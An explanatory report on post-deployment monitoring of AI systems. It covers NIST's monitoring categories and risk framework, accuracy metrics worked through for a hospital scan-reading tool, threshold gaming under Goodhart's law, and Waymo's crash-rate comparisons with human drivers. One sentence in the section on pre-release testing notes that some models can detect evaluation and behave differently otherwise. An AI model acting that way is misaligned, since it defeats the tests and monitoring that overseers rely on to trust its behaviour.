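# Post-deployment performance monitoring of AI systems against safety benchmarks

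## What it means to monitor an AI system in use

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring an artificial intelligence (AI) system after people have begun to use it for real work. A hospital that uses software to find a disease on scans, for example, can count how many diseased patients the software flags, how many healthy patients it flags by mistake, and whether either count has changed since the hospital began using it. Operators of driverless cars count crashes per mile, and companies that run chatbots check samples of conversations for wrong or harmful replies. Assessing safety requires comparing such measurements with a safety benchmark, which is a stated rate or level, such as the crash rate of human drivers or a minimum share of diseased patients found.

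Engineers monitored running software long before modern AI. By 2008 they were converging on DevOps, a set of practices that spread automated quality checks across the whole life of a program. MLOps later did the same for machine learning, software that learns its behaviour from data. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) judge that DevOps and MLOps tools cover only a small part of what more advanced AI needs, and that the field still lacks validated methods and a common vocabulary. Their study, NIST AI 800-4, comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

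### NIST's definition and six categories

Rao and colleagues count a system as deployed once it enters "at least partial working operation", which includes a pilot on a single hospital ward. They define monitoring as any type of measurement, continuous or occasional, including tracking, evaluation and data collection. Their scope covers the system and the components that interact with it directly, but not the spread of AI through the economy or its effects on society at large. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argue for a broader scope in *Position*, urging governments to combine information on where companies integrate models, how people use the resulting applications, and what incidents and impacts follow, in order to link use with harm.

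The NIST team built its categories from what practitioners write and say. It drafted an initial scheme from 23 papers, with some help from three language models that proposed ways to group the abstracts. In April and May 2025 it held three online workshops for federal staff, outside experts and members of NIST's AI Consortium. Rao and colleagues report over 250 attendees in total, but their figures for the individual workshops add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the team expanded its reading list to 87 papers. The result is a good overview of what people in the field find difficult, but it does not estimate how often deployed systems fail.

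Six categories came out of this work. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to a tool that reads scans.

| Category | Question | Example for a scan-reading tool |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of diseased scans that it flags |
| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Hours of downtime; scans that never reach the tool |
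| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | How often radiologists dismiss a correct flag |
| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Attempts to tamper with images |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Use on patients outside the approved group |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Effects on health across a whole region |

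Performance against a safety benchmark is mainly a matter of functionality. Human factors matter when the way people handle the outputs changes how often the final answer is right, and the other four categories matter here only when they affect accuracy. The words "as intended" are important because a system's success or failure can only be judged against a purpose. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the online text of the EU AI Act's definitions, likewise defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, meaning the use its maker has specified.

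Rao and colleagues wrote mainly with generative AI in mind, which produces text, images or other new content. The scan reader is predictive AI. The glossary in *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in real settings, reserves that term for systems that mainly infer predictions from input data, typically to inform a decision. The NIST authors say their concepts also apply to other types of AI. Functionality is easy to apply to predictive AI, because a yes-or-no prediction is simpler to mark right or wrong than a page of prose.

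### Models and systems, vendors and deployers

Monitoring depends on the difference between an AI model and an AI system. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that many of them blurred the boundary. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and an architecture (the structure that arranges them), and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

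In the hospital, the model turns an image into a score between 0 and 1. The system also includes the software that fetches the image from the scanner, the threshold above which a score becomes a flag, and the screen on which a radiologist sees it. If a scanner update alters the images, the flags may become wrong even though the model hasn't changed, and retesting the model on its old images would not reveal the problem. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) note more generally in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that failures can arise in data collection or in the connections between subsystems. The distinction between model and system can also determine where blame falls. Sun and colleagues describe a case in which a Chinese court convicted the developers of the app AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court placed the fault in the system they had built, whose components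 had elicited the behaviour from the underlying model.

The organisation that makes or sells a system is its vendor. EU law uses the term "provider" for anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. The organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as the hospital, is the deployer. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that a deployer may become a provider under conditions set out in the Act.

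The hospital lacks the vendor's knowledge of the model and when its versions changed, and the vendor lacks the hospital's patient records and biopsy results, which show whether a flag was right. "Post-market monitoring" is the legal name for the vendor's share of the work. Under the AI Act, it means collecting and reviewing experience from use to spot any need for corrective action. A hospital that checks its own tool is doing post-deployment monitoring, but not post-market monitoring. Participants in the NIST workshops repeatedly asked who should monitor, and Rao and colleagues list the question as unsettled, although the law already assigns some duties.

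### Tests, audits and trials

Monitoring begins after an AI system goes on the market and has no natural end. A test before release takes place once, or once per version, on cases the vendor has gathered in advance. Its purpose, in the AI Act's terms, is to confirm the performance the vendor expects. The Act also recognises temporary testing in real-world conditions, which still takes place before the product goes on the market.

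An audit requires independent assessors and a verdict against a standard, whereas anyone can monitor a system, including its vendor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes audits of the companies that build the most capable AI, in which independent experts with access to confidential information verify a company's safety claims and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. An audit's conclusions can quickly become outdated because the model, the software around it and users' behaviour all change. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion may mislead within days or weeks, so they want auditors to pair periodic reviews with continuous automated monitoring. The terms are still used inconsistently. Vadlamani and colleagues use "auditing" for the continuous statistical checking of deployed systems, which most others would call monitoring,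 and one participant in the NIST workshops asked how the two differ.

Clinical trials test for cause by randomly assigning people to use a tool or go without it, so any sizeable difference between the groups is probably due to the tool. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a small trial of this design with 68 students. Those with access to a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. Ordinary monitoring has no control group. It can show that a hospital's tool now misses 15% of diseased scans, but not how many of those patients the doctors would have missed on their own.

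### Why tests before release do not settle the matter

Rao and colleagues value testing before release but also want monitoring afterwards. They argue that a controlled test cannot reproduce the variety of real use. Many AI systems are also non-deterministic, meaning the same input can produce different outputs, so a single score captures only a sample of their behaviour. Benchmarks, which score a system on a fixed set of questions or cases, usually leave out the servers, tools and filters that surround the model in use. Some models can also detect when they are being evaluated, and may behave differently at other times.

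Not all of this applies to every system. A conventional image classifier returns the same score for the same scan each time and cannot detect that it is being tested, but the setting in which it is used can still change. The *Request For Public Comment* (2025) from the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, lists what can change around such a product: clinical practice, the mix of patients, the input data, the hospital's infrastructure, and users' habits. Vendors evaluate many AI-enabled devices mainly on past data or static benchmarks, methods the agency describes as "not designed to predict behavior" in changing, real-world environments. Performance on the day of launch can therefore differ from the test result, and it can keep changing afterwards.

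The way people use a model can alone create a very large gap between its test results and its performance in use. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. They randomly assigned each participant to use either one of three language models or whatever the participant would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was worse than the control group.

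The transcripts show that accuracy was lost in the communication between participants and models. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message left out some of the information in the scenario. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but participants often left it out of their final answers. Scores on medical licensing exam questions did not predict these failures. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a topic while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Using another language model to play the patient did not help much, because the simulated patients did better than real people and their results correlated only weakly with the human ones.

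All three models date from 2024 and far stronger ones have replaced them, so the percentages are out of date. Newer models may also ask better questions. But the loss arose largely in the exchange between person and machine, and a higher score for the machine alone, already near 95%, could not have revealed it. The rheumatology students gained a great deal from similar software, which suggests that the effect depends heavily on who is using it and for what. Someone has to measure that effect with the actual users, because a vendor cannot infer it from a benchmark test.

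### Measuring accuracy: a worked example

A hypothetical hospital tool checks 10,000 scans a month for one disease, which appears in 10% of them. Its results at launch, per 1,000 scans, are as follows.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool flags the scan** | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| **Tool does not flag the scan** | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

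Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, set out the standard measures that follow from such a table.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags: 90 / (90 + 10) = 90%.
- **Specificity** is the share of people without the condition whom the system leaves unflagged: 810 / (810 + 90) = 90%.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged people who have the condition: 90 / (90 + 90) = 50%.

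Half of the flags are false alarms, even though the tool is right about 90% of diseased scans and 90% of healthy ones. Healthy scans outnumber diseased ones nine to one, so wrongly flagging 10% of the healthy scans produces as many flags as correctly flagging 90% of the diseased ones. Over a month, the hospital must deal with 900 false alarms, and the tool misses 100 diseased patients. Overall accuracy, the share of all scans that the tool gets right, does not show how many diseased patients the tool misses. Accuracy is 90% here, and it would also be 90% for a tool that never flagged anyone.

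Positive predictive value depends on how common the disease is. If only 5% of the scans showed the disease and the tool's sensitivity and specificity stayed at 90%, 1,000 scans would yield 45 correct flags and 95 false alarms, and the positive predictive value would fall to 32%. Monaghan and colleagues treat sensitivity and specificity as stable properties of a test for most purposes, but note that differences between populations can shift them too. A hospital that monitored only positive predictive value could therefore mistake a change in its patients for a fault in its tool.

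Both rates also depend on the threshold. Monaghan and colleagues give the example of a blood measure for prostate cancer that had 98% sensitivity and 16% specificity at a cutoff of 0.08, and 72% sensitivity and 57% specificity at 0.15. A vendor who moves the threshold in a software update therefore changes how many patients the tool misses, even if the model stays the same. Radiologists' decisions also affect how many cases are caught. If radiologists wrongly dismissed 9 of the 90 correct flags and found none of the 10 missed cases themselves, they and the tool together would catch 81 of 100 diseased patients.

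All of these calculations require ground truth, the right answer for each scan, established independently of the tool. Medical researchers used to call the source of that answer a gold standard. According to *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, many now prefer "reference standard" because that source can be wrong. In daily use, the right answer is often late or missing.

Two further measures apply to the scores behind the flags. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match actual outcomes. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 of the patients it gives a 20% risk turn out to have the disease. The area under the curve is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Van Calster, Collins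 and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing every risk estimate from a good cancer model by 100 would leave its area under the curve unchanged but make even women at extremely high risk appear safe.

Each of these figures comes from a limited number of patients, and a confidence interval shows how uncertain it is. A 95% interval is calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 samples. The cancer model that Van Calster and colleagues examined had an area under the curve of 0.91 among 894 women, with an interval from 0.89 to 0.93. For the hospital's tool, 90 correct flags among 100 diseased scans give a sensitivity interval of roughly 83% to 94%. A full month, with 900 correct flags among 1,000 diseased scans, narrows it to about 88% to 92%.

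## Measurement as a function of risk management

A sensitivity of 90%, with an interval from 88% to 92%, shows a hospital roughly how often its tool misses disease. The hospital needs risk management to determine how much a miss harms the patient, how many misses to accept, and who must act if the number grows. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the severity of its consequences. A tool that misses 100 strokes a month therefore carries a greater risk than one that misses 100 slow-growing tumours a month, even if both have a sensitivity of 90%.

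### NIST's framework and its status

That definition comes from the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST released on 26 January 2023. According to the framework's summary, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), Congress called for the framework in a 2020 law, and organisations of any size and in any sector may use it voluntarily. An online companion, the Playbook, suggests actions for each part of the framework. NIST calls it "neither a checklist nor set of steps", and organisations may use as many or as few of its suggestions as they like.

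The home page of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* carries a notice that version 1.0 "is being revised", but NIST had not published a revised version by December 2026. The agency plans to update the Playbook after the framework. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. This instruction applies most directly to the framework's passages about diverse teams and the environmental impact of AI. Its effect on the passage about fairness is harder to predict, because it names "equity", which is close to fairness, but not fairness itself. Monitoring in production is not among the topics NIST was told to remove.

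In the meantime, NIST has added to the framework without replacing it. It published a supplement on generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for another, on critical infrastructure such as power and water, in April 2026. NIST now groups its AI work under the heading "super intelligence", but its overview page *Super intelligence* (2017, last changed on 30 September 2026) still lists the framework under its old name.

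### Govern, Map, Measure and Manage

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets its policies and assigns responsibility. Under Map, it works out what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it analyses and tracks those risks, and under Manage, it responds to them. Govern applies throughout the other three. NIST expects most organisations to start with Govern and then move to Map, but it doesn't prescribe an order and wants them to repeat the work throughout a system's life.

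The hospital could apply the four functions to its scan-reading tool as follows.

| Function | What the organisation settles | The hospital's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Who owns the risk | The medical director answers for harm from the tool |
| Map | Which harm could occur | A diseased patient goes untreated because the tool leaves the scan unflagged and no radiologist spots the disease |
| Measure | Which number to track | Monthly sensitivity, with its confidence interval |
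| Manage | What to do about a bad result | If sensitivity falls below 85%, the head of radiology must investigate and may switch the tool off |

The 85% figure allows a fall of five percentage points from the baseline of 90% at launch. This tolerance margin is the largest fall the hospital accepts before someone must act. At 85%, the tool would miss 150 diseased patients a month instead of 100. The hospital could have chosen a different baseline, such as the performance of its own radiologists.

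Measure turns the mapped harm into a rate that people can compare with an agreed level. Without it, the head of radiology would have to rely on impressions, such as a colleague's sense that the tool has been missing more cases lately. NIST wants organisations to compare their measurements with performance benchmarks, report the uncertainty and document the results formally. Measurements also help managers justify a choice between conflicting aims, for instance when the more accurate of two models is harder to explain.

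### The four parts of Measure

NIST splits Measure into four categories, each with numbered subcategories that describe an outcome. Measure 1 concerns the choice of metrics. Organisations start with their most significant risks and record any that they will not or cannot measure. They regularly check whether their metrics are still appropriate, with help from independent assessors or from internal experts who did not build the system. NIST points out in the Playbook that the right metric depends on who needs the result and why. A hospital manager planning staff time may care most about the 900 false alarms a month, whereas the medical director needs to know about the 100 missed patients.

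Measure 2, the longest category, covers the evaluation of the system itself. Its thirteen subcategories include safety, security, privacy and performance in conditions similar to those of intended use. Under Measure 2.4, the functionality and behaviour of the system and its components "are monitored when in production". The Playbook, as reproduced by the legal news site JD Supra, recommends recording how metrics in production differ from the same metrics in pre-deployment testing. For the hospital, this means calculating sensitivity each month the same way it did at launch, since a change of method could look like a change in the tool.

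Measure 2.11 states that "fairness and bias" are "evaluated and results are documented". It specifies no metric or maximum gap between groups. An overall figure can hide a large gap. Suppose 800 of the month's 1,000 diseased patients are men and 200 are women, and the tool flags 95% of the men and 70% of the women. It then flags 760 men and 140 women, so its overall sensitivity is still 90%.

NIST's Measure 3 covers tracking risks over time, including unanticipated risks that a fixed set of metrics may not reveal. NIST also asks organisations to give users and affected communities a way to report problems and appeal outcomes. A radiologist who notices that the tool fails on patients with metal implants could report this long before the monthly sensitivity changed noticeably, because such patients are few.

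Under Measure 4, organisations consult people who know the setting, and use data from the field, to check whether their methods measure performance accurately. The hospital might, for example, count a patient as healthy if no diagnosis appears in its own records within a year. If 40 of the 100 diseased patients the tool missed were diagnosed at another hospital, the records would show only 960 diseased patients, of whom the tool had flagged 900. Sensitivity would appear to be 94% when it was 90%. A doctor who knew where patients went for treatment might notice the error, which recalculating the figure from the same records would not reveal.

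### The matching ISO standards

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is one of two international standards with similar requirements. It covers how an organisation manages AI as a whole. Its clause on performance evaluation requires the organisation to decide what to monitor and measure, which methods will give valid results, and when to take and analyse the measurements. The organisation must also carry out internal audits, and its top management must review the results. Outside auditors can certify an organisation against the standard. A certificate shows that a vendor has a monitoring process, but it does not show that a particular diagnostic tool detects, for example, 90% of patients with a disease.

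ISO 14971 is a risk management standard for manufacturers of medical devices. A manufacturer sets its criteria for acceptable risk in advance, then collects information during production and after sale, including from users. It must review whether this information reveals a hazard it had not recognised or a risk that is no longer acceptable. If so, it must decide whether to reassess the risk and consider whether devices already in use need action. For example, the manufacturer of an AI tool that reads medical scans would start such a review if it learned that the tool misreads images from a new type of scanner.

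Of the three documents, ISO 14971 links new information to a decision most firmly, because the manufacturer must compare what it learns with criteria it has already written down. NIST's framework covers more of the deployer's work. None specifies a minimum sensitivity, and all are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Rao and colleagues cite López-Dávila's finding that the ISO standards under assessment and the EU AI Act define "AI system" differently, so a vendor that follows an ISO standard cannot assume it has covered everything the Act does.

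### When measuring reduces risk

Measuring a risk reduces it only if the result leads someone to act differently. This depends on whether the metric tracks the harm, whether the organisation set a threshold beforehand, and whether someone has the authority to act.

A badly chosen metric can barely change while harm grows. If the tool's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80% and its specificity did not change, it would miss 200 diseased patients a month instead of 100, but its overall accuracy would fall only from 90% to 89%.

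Setting the threshold in advance matters because people who already know the result can choose a level that the tool passes. A hospital that has paid for a tool and rearranged its work around it has reasons to accept 84%. Participants in NIST's workshops asked whether anyone had established performance baselines. Rao and colleagues report that the participants also wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction.

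NIST leaves those thresholds to each organisation. Its framework does not prescribe a risk tolerance (how much risk an organisation is ready to bear), and NIST accepts that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where people cannot agree on one. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (2022) contrasts this kind of guidance with the rules in older industries. Proposals for managing AI risk were mainly qualitative, while US law limits how many kilowatt hours a refrigerator of a given capacity may use in a year. NIST's approach makes sense because its framework covers both film recommendations and cancer scans, and no single error rate could suit both. But it also allows a hospital to follow every step while setting a threshold so low that its tool could hardly fail.

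A well-chosen threshold achieves little if nobody has the authority to act when performance falls below it. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". The framework addresses this in its Manage function, where Manage 4.1 states that "post-deployment AI system monitoring plans are implemented". These plans include ways to override the system, respond to incidents and take it out of service. Under Manage 2.4, organisations assign responsibility for bypassing or deactivating a system whose performance is inconsistent with its intended use.

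The *Manage* chapter of NIST's Playbook lists circumstances that may justify deactivating a system, including a risk above the tolerance threshold, a repair the organisation lacks the capacity to make, and an impending danger it cannot reduce in time. NIST advises organisations to prepare backup systems, preserve evidence, investigate the cause and set criteria for bringing the system back. In the framework itself, NIST is firmer about extreme cases: if severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent, deployment should cease safely until the organisation can manage the risk.

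Suspending a failing tool can increase missed diagnoses if radiologists would catch fewer cases without it. Suppose sensitivity has fallen to 80%, and radiologists wrongly dismiss one correct flag in ten and find none of the cases the tool misses. Together they catch 720 of the month's 1,000 diseased patients. If radiologists working alone would catch 780, suspending the tool prevents 60 missed diagnoses a month. If they would catch only 700, because they are short of time, suspension adds 20. The head of radiology therefore needs an estimate of unaided performance before the alarm sounds, and enough staff to read the scans without the tool. For the same reason, the hospital's plan requires an investigation when sensitivity falls below 85% but leaves suspension to judgement.

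The hospital can stop using the tool on its own wards, but usually only the vendor can repair the model or warn every other hospital that uses it, so a plan that names one person at the hospital should also name a contact at the vendor. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin about a workshop with more than 400 participants, still lists clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users as an area for future work. A plan may also fail because nobody wants to use it. NIST acknowledges that its framework alone will not provide the right incentives, which depend on commitment from senior managers.

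### Goodhart's law and the streetlight effect

Participants in NIST's workshops objected to the idea that more measurement means more safety, partly because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of statistical patterns to break down once people use them for control. Rao and colleagues report that participants considered this a major challenge even where an organisation has balanced its incentives carefully.

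The hospital could run into this problem if its contract paid the vendor a bonus for sensitivity above 90%. The vendor could earn the bonus by lowering the threshold for a flag, without improving the model. Suppose this raised sensitivity to 95% but cut specificity to 70%. The tool would then produce 3,650 flags a month instead of 1,800, and 2,700 of them would be false alarms. Under this load, radiologists might wrongly dismiss 20% of correct flags, up from 10%. They would then catch the disease in 760 patients a month, down from 810, even though the tool's sensitivity had risen.

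One way to discourage gaming is to track measures that are hard to inflate at the same time. Moving the threshold raises sensitivity at the expense of specificity, so a contract that set a minimum for both would have blocked the vendor's shortcut. A better way is to measure closer to the harm by counting the diseased patients whom the tool and the radiologists catch between them. NIST warns that people can game measurements, and its provisions for independent assessors and regular reassessment of metrics also help. A hospital that changes its metric loses the comparison with earlier months, but it can reduce this problem by calculating the old and new metrics side by side for a while. These steps make the easiest ways of gaming the figure less rewarding, but they do not remove the pressure on the vendor.

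The streetlight effect is the tendency to search where data are easy to find. Hospitals are prone to it because doctors usually order biopsies for patients the tool has flagged. These biopsies provide the positive predictive value at no extra cost, but not the number of unflagged patients who have the disease. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, the tool would miss another 100 patients each month, all among those nobody had checked. The positive predictive value would fall only from 50% to 47%, which a busy department could easily overlook.

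NIST first has organisations document the risks they cannot measure. It adds that being unable to measure a risk does not mean the risk is high or low. Such a record does not identify missed patients, but it can stop managers from treating a lack of data as evidence of safety. Measure 3.2 also has organisations consider other ways to track risks that have no good metric.

The hospital can also collect the data it lacks on unflagged scans by having radiologists re-read a random sample of them. If sensitivity is 90%, about 100 of the 8,200 unflagged scans each month show the disease, so a careful second reading of 500 should find about 6 cases. If sensitivity is 85%, it should find about 9. These counts are too close for one month's sample to reliably distinguish 90% sensitivity from 85%, and reading more scans takes radiologists away from other patients.

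## Safety benchmarks and what they compare

The hospital must choose a baseline before it can set a tolerance margin. It could compare its scan-reading tool's performance with a benchmark score, the accuracy the vendor reported when a regulator authorised the tool, the tool's sensitivity at launch, results from other hospitals that use it, or the performance of radiologists. The tool can do well in one comparison and badly in another.

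| Safety benchmark | What meeting it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a benchmark test | The tool does as well on real patients as on a fixed set of cases | Whether that score is good enough for these patients |
| Accuracy reported at authorisation | The regulator's evidence holds at this hospital | Whether better tools or methods now exist |
| Local baseline | The tool has not become worse since launch | Whether it was good enough at launch |
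| The same tool at other sites | This hospital is not doing unusually badly | Whether every site is doing badly |
| Human performance | The tool errs less often than the people in the comparison | Whether they are the right people, and whether the tool makes new kinds of error |

### Test scores, baselines and other hospitals

A benchmark tests every product on the same cases, so it helps a hospital choose between tools. It is a weaker standard for a tool already in use, because the score usually covers only the model. Bean and colleagues found that people using a model can do far worse than the model by itself.

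The accuracy reported at authorisation usually comes from a study of the product itself, on patients from a limited number of hospitals. A hospital that uses this figure should check its uncertainty. If the tool found 184 of 200 diseased patients in the study, its sensitivity was 92%, with a 95% interval from about 87% to 95%, so a local figure of 90% would not be evidence of a decline. The tool's positive predictive value also depends on how common the disease is. If half the scans in the study showed the disease, the value could be 90% there but 50% at a hospital where the disease is rarer.

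A local baseline avoids much of this difficulty because the hospital compares the tool's current performance with its earlier performance on the hospital's own patients and scanners. But a tool that missed 40% of diseased patients in its first month could keep missing 40% for years and still match its baseline. An overall baseline also doesn't show whether the tool works equally well for men and women. To check that, the hospital needs a separate benchmark for each group.

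A registry that pools results from many hospitals can show that a tool has performed badly at one of them from the start. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry, for example, lets hospitals compare their results from imaging AI with those of others. If a tool finds 90% of diseased patients elsewhere but 75% at one hospital, that hospital has reason to examine its scanners, the threshold it uses and its patient population.

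A gap between hospitals can reflect differences in their patients rather than a fault in the tool. Suppose the tool finds 95% of advanced tumours and 80% of early ones wherever it is used. A hospital where two-thirds of the tumours are advanced will record a sensitivity of 90%, and a hospital where one-third are advanced will record 85%. A ranking of hospitals also cannot reveal a failure they all share. If a software update cut sensitivity by ten points everywhere, each hospital would keep its rank. Where a registry treats the radiologist's report as the right answer, it measures agreement with radiologists, so it counts a tumour that both the tool and the radiologist miss as a success.

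Human performance is the most relevant benchmark for the hospital's decision, since its radiologists would otherwise read the scans alone. Suppose that alone they would catch 780 of the month's 1,000 diseased patients. The tool flags 900 of the 1,000, but if radiologists dismiss a tenth of those flags, they catch 810 with its help, which is 30 more than they would alone instead of 120 more. The hospital should therefore compare radiologists who have the tool with radiologists who don't, and count both missed patients and false alarms for each group.

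Driverless cars have the most developed human benchmark because police record many crashes and governments estimate how far people drive. Hospitals, by contrast, do not routinely count the diagnoses that radiologists miss.

### How Waymo builds a human crash rate

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities, and by the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) gives the company's main results, which are 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had and 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or a death. Waymo's data page puts the rate at 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77. Over the same distance, drivers at the benchmark rate would have had about 1,020 injury crashes, and Waymo's cars had about 180. These counts include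 every injury crash, whoever was at fault.

The human figure comes from *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (2023), by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. They divided the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes by the number of miles people drove in the same areas, including only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways.

The human crash rate is much higher when it counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that travels 100 miles and then hits a car from outside its fleet has the same rate as each of them, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with one crash per 200 miles. In 2022, US drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed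 vehicles per million miles.

Waymo then adjusts the human crash rate for where its cars drive. Suppose people have 2 crashes per million miles in a city's suburbs and 6 in its centre, and drive the same distance in each, so the city's overall rate is 4. If Waymo does three-quarters of its driving in the centre, the human rate for that mix of driving is 5. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe a driverless service in San Francisco that moved into denser areas after its commercial launch. The human rate for the streets it used rose to over 30% above the county's.

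The next adjustment is for unreported crashes. Driverless car companies have had to report even slight contacts to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, and 41% of Waymo's reported collisions changed the vehicles' speed by less than one mile per hour. In contrast, NHTSA estimates that 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of those with injuries go unreported to the police. Waymo therefore concentrates on injuries and airbag deployments, and raises the human injury rate to allow for the missing 32%. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments and still finds 82% fewer crashes.

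Waymo calculates confidence intervals by treating crashes as a Poisson process, in which independent events occur at a steady average rate. Assuming the human rate is exact, about 180 crashes against an expected 1,020 gives a reduction of between 79% and 85%. The 95% reduction in serious crashes is less certain, with an interval of about 85% to 99%, because it is based on about 3 crashes against an expected 58. These intervals account only for chance variation in the number of crashes. Waymo acknowledges that it cannot easily put an interval around the estimate of unreported injuries, and that under-reporting may vary by city.

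Waymo's injury-crash rates by city show how much the choice of human benchmark matters.

| City | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta area | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's crash rate varies much less between cities than the human benchmark does. Its cars crash slightly more often in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but the reduction relative to the human benchmark is larger in San Francisco because the benchmark there is more than three times as high.

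### An outside comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, addressed the reporting problem by removing minor incidents from the driverless total instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 incidents from 2021 to 2024, involving several companies, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the incidents.

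Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two such crashes there. *Report: Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (Streetsblog USA, 2026) suggests that the weaker result in San Francisco may reflect inconsistency in which crashes people report to the police.

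In the IIHS figures, Waymo's overall injury crash rate is 81% below that of human drivers, close to the company's own result. But the human rates behind the two results are very different. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues use 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo uses 6.71. Waymo's correction for unreported injuries accounts for a factor of only about 1.5. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, since the IIHS team took the whole urban area, while Waymo gives most weight to the streets its cars use. Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate under both methods, so the direction of the result looks secure, but the exact percentage for any one city is much less certain.

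### Objections and replies

An obvious objection is that Waymo is analysing its own safety. Waymo replies that its methods have passed peer review and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The IIHS study is stronger support because outsiders chose the method, but it is not fully independent of Waymo. It relies on Waymo's mileage figures, and Waymo and IIHS staff helped write the field's guidelines for such studies, the *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025).

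Both comparisons also depend on operators' own crash descriptions or reports. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify crashes from the operators' written accounts, then checked the results against separately recorded data on where the vehicles made contact. The contact data showed that the driverless car had struck the other party in 26 crashes, but the language model, following the operator's wording, identified only 7 of them. This kind of slant in the wording affects judgements about who hit whom more than counts of injuries or airbag deployments.

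US law does not require companies to report how far their driverless cars travel. Companies other than Waymo publish little or nothing, so the IIHS team could compare only Waymo with human drivers. A company with a poor record has a reason to withhold its mileage. The results therefore cannot establish that driverless cars in general are safer than people.

The choice of comparison drivers is also open to dispute. The average human crash rate includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and people in old cars. Waymo argues that the average is the right measure of its effect on the roads as they are. It adds that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate in the same way. Insurance data offer a partial test. In a study covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and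 90% fewer than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which suggests that newer cars explain little of the difference.

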